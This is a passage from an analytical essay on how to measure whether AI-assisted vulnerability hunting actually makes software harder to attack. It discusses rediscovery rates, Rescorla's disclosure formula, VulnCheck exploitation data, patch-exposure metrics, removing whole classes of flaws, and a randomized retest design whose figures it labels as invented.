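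Both estimates may be accurate for the flaws they cover. RAND's flaws came from professionals who had reasons to choose ones that others would miss. RAND could also count only public rediscoveries, so it would have missed a criminal who quietly found the same flaw. The other study used projects that many people search at once, often with the same fuzzers, and two people are more likely to find the same flaw when more people are searching. RAND's report also casts doubt on whether one repair will stop a determined attacker. Geer and Callas (2017), in *To Burn or Not to Burn*, quote its conclusion that a serious attacker can always get an affordable secret flaw for almost any target.

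AI could raise the rediscovery rate because attackers and defenders can now use the same models. Two people who give the same model the same code and a similar request will often find the same flaws, just as repeated runs of one model do. AI also makes searching cheaper, so more people will search.

The data from 2026 are limited but point that way. Lang (2026), who works on encryption software at Red Hat, reported in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw during the embargo, the private period before a fix is public. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had duplicate reports. The invalid reports had all been different so far.

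In the same discussion, ROI AI (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, described sending a dozen or so reports to one large project without hearing that any was a duplicate. This can understate how often people find the same flaws, because the first person to report a flaw is never told it is a duplicate. If a third of bugs had exactly two reports and the rest had one, a quarter of all reports would be duplicates, and a dozen reports would include no duplicates about 3% of the time. The project was also a different one and may not have checked every report yet. All these collisions were between people trying to help, so they suggest, but don't prove, that attackers with the same tools are finding the same flaws.

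Rescorla worked out when a high rediscovery rate makes it worth reporting a flaw at all. Publishing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw, and some of them will attack machines that don't have the fix yet. Let C_pub be the cost of those attacks, C_priv the cost of secret attacks before anyone publishes, and p the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently. Publishing reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

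p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

The table shows how many times more harm the secret attacks would have to do than the public ones.

| Rediscovery rate | Source of the rate | C_priv must exceed C_pub by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND, one year | 16.5 |
| 15–20% | Herr, Schneier and Morris, one year | 5.7–4 |
| 33% | Bagnall's impression of Samba | 2 |

The first two rows overstate the hurdle because p should cover the whole life of the software, not one year. Still, the formula gives reason to doubt that finding more flaws helps when software is widely installed and people patch it slowly. AI probably raises p, but as Bagnall points out, it also makes it easier to build an attack from a published patch, which raises C_pub. The case is much simpler for an online service whose owner runs every copy. The owner can install the fix before anyone else learns of the flaw, so C_pub is close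 to zero and almost any chance of rediscovery justifies the repair.

### Fourteen out of 1,061

VulnCheck keeps a list of vulnerabilities with evidence of use in real attacks. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that the list included 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had discovered with AI (1.3%), compared with 1.4% of all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. It also included one of the 126 CVEs that Garrity traced to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Garrity concluded that attackers were no more likely to target AI-found flaws than others and that vendors had overhyped the danger, but that it was too early to know whether this would last.

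The samples are small. The 95% interval is 0.8% to 2.2% for 14 out of 1,061 and 0.1% to 4.4% for one out of 126, so the Glasswing rate could be three times the average or a tenth of it.

The two percentages also measure different things. The 1.4% divides all 495 flaws that joined the list in the half-year, whatever their age, by the number of CVEs published in the same months, which must have been about 35,000. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year. So at most 347 were both published and exploited within the half-year, or about 1.0% of the CVEs published in that time. If the AI-found flaws were all equally recent, attackers used them slightly more often than the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

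Attackers had also had little time to exploit the newly published flaws. The median exploited flaw was added to the list 80 days after its publication, and CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that the largest AI search programmes started only in April and May. A flaw published in mid-May had about 45 days to appear in the count. The largest batch, Microsoft's July update, came too late to be included. It fixed a record 622 vulnerabilities, three times June's record of 206.

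Attribution to AI is also incomplete. Garrity combined a list from a Berkeley research group with a personal list of flaws credited to Anthropic. Many researchers use AI without mentioning it, so some of the "other" vulnerabilities were also found with AI, which would hide part of any difference. Many flaws found with AI never get their own CVE, as with the 271 in Firefox 150.

Defenders look for flaws so they can fix them before attackers use them. Even with perfect data, a low exploitation rate could therefore mean either that the fixes prevented attacks or that attackers would not have used most of the flaws anyway. If attackers used 14 of the 1,061 flaws, the rate would be 1.3% whether they would have used 200 without the fixes or only the same 14. VulnCheck's figure is reasonable evidence that publishing AI-found flaws had not set off a wave of attacks by June, but it does not measure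 how many attacks the fixes prevented.

Knowing when attackers first used each of the 14 flaws would help. If they were using a flaw before its publication, the AI system found a flaw that attackers already had, but too late. If they started afterwards, they may have learned of the flaw from the fix, which is the harm that Rescorla's formula counts.

### Installing fixes and removing whole classes

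Four measures come closer to showing whether attacks have become harder. The time until people install a fix is the easiest to measure, because the company already has the records. Of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, 379 had no evidence of exploitation until after publication. For those, prompt installation would probably have protected most machines, whoever found the flaw. Earlier discovery could have helped with the other 116, but only if the AI system had found those flaws.

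The share is probably higher among the flaws that attackers use most. The cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries found that attackers had first used most of the top exploited flaws of 2023 before a fix existed (Schneier on Security, *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, 2024). They also found that attackers have the most success within two years of a flaw becoming public.

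To measure how quickly fixes are installed, a company can add up the days that each machine runs without an available fix. If 1,000 machines get a fix at an even pace over 60 days, they are exposed for 30,000 machine-days. If they get it over six days, they are exposed for 3,000. The target depends on the software. Bagnall describes colleagues whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades of large cloud systems, while their own workstations update curl automatically. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* adds that some older devices can't be patched. If an AI system finds twenty more flaws in such a device, the owner has reason to isolate or replace it, but the findings shouldn't be counted as repairs.

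A company can also count the classes of flaw it has made impossible. This measure works whether flaws are sparse or dense, because an attacker can't find a flaw that the code no longer allows. Gaynor's *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* describes an old program in which every database query was open to SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into ordinary input such as a name. The team wrote a single safe function for running queries and moved every query to it, many by automatic search and replace, rather than repairing each query separately. An automatic check then rejected any new code that bypassed the function. This removed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and kept them from returning.

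This is one engineer's account of one project, and Gaynor works for Anthropic, but the method is well established. By Gaynor's count, six of the ten most common causes of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 suit this kind of repair. The effect can be measured by counting the places in the code where the dangerous pattern can occur before and after the repair. By this measure, an AI red team that reports five injection flaws may have added very little if the company patches only those five queries, but a great deal if it changes all 3,000.

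### Comparing with products that nobody tested

Attacks rise and fall for many reasons, so counting them before and after AI red teaming isn't enough to measure its effect. For example, content management systems, the software behind many websites, made up a third of the exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded. That was a larger share than usual, and no company's own repairs caused it. A comparison product that the AI system did not test helps separate the effect of the red teaming from the trend.

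Suppose a company runs two online shops on separate code, and each had ten security incidents last year. The AI system tests only the first. This year the first shop has six incidents and the second has twelve. The first shop's incidents fell by 40%, but the increase at the second suggests they would otherwise have risen by 20%, so the AI testing may have halved them.

If the company chose the first shop because it was in trouble, incidents there might have fallen anyway, so the company should choose at random which one to test first. Attackers may also have moved from the first shop to the second, which would make the effect look larger than it was. With incident counts this small, chance could also explain the whole difference. Serious break-ins are so rare that most companies would wait years for a usable result.

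### A before-and-after retest

A company can get an answer much sooner by paying people to attack it. The test measures how long a new, independent team with a fixed budget takes to achieve a serious compromise that the company defined in advance, such as using an ordinary account to read another customer's payment records.

The team from the worked example could make two copies of the same frozen version. In copy A, developers fix only the 58 flaws that the fuzzers and auditors found. In copy B, they also fix the 18 that only the AI system found. The difference between the copies is what AI red teaming added. Comparing January's software with June's would also include everything else that changed.

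Sixteen teams each attack one copy for up to 120 hours. A coin toss decides which copy each team gets, and nobody tells the team which one it has. No team has seen any earlier findings. All the results below are invented.

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws repaired | 58 | 76 |
| Hours to compromise | 14, 22, 31, 38, 47, 60, 85 | 35, 58, 90, 110 |
| Teams that ran out of time | 1 | 4 |
| Total hours of attack | 417 | 773 |
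| Hours per compromise | 60 | 193 |

For each copy, the company can divide the total hours spent by all teams by the number of compromises. This counts 120 hours for each team that failed. Averaging only the successful times would leave those teams out, and most of them were on the safer copy. The calculation assumes that a team's chance of breaking in stays about the same from hour to hour. On this measure, copy B is 3.2 times as hard to break into.

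With a compromises on one copy and b on the other, the 95% interval for the ratio comes from multiplying and dividing it by

exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

With seven and four compromises, this factor is about 3.4, so the interval runs from 0.95 to 11. The AI system's repairs probably made the software harder to attack, but the test can't rule out that they had no effect, and the size of any gain is very uncertain.

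The company can still compare the result with a prediction. If about 20 flaws remain in copy B, copy A has about 38. If every flaw were equally easy to find and use, teams would need about 1.9 times as long on copy B. If the actual ratio of times were well above 1.9, that would suggest the AI system had found the flaws attackers reach first. A ratio close to 1 would suggest it had found the ones they rarely reach. Sixteen teams are too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

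To have an 80% chance of detecting a true threefold gain, a study needs about 26 compromises in total, or roughly 38 teams at the success rate above. At $100 an hour, even the 16 hypothetical teams would cost $119,000. AI agents are far cheaper. At the median of $168 a run from AISI's simulated network, 38 runs would cost about $6,400, though real software may cost more to attack.

The attacking agents' model should come from a different company than the model that searched for the flaws. Copy B no longer has the flaws that the first model found, so retesting with that model would make the software look much safer than it is. A few human teams are also worth including, because they may find flaws that the first model missed and because some attackers are people.

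A year later, the company should also repeat the test on copies A and B and the then-current release, using the newest models as attackers. New code will have introduced new flaws by then. If the attackers break the current release as quickly as copy A, the security gain is gone and the company needs another search. If they break all three much faster than before, the attackers' tools have improved.
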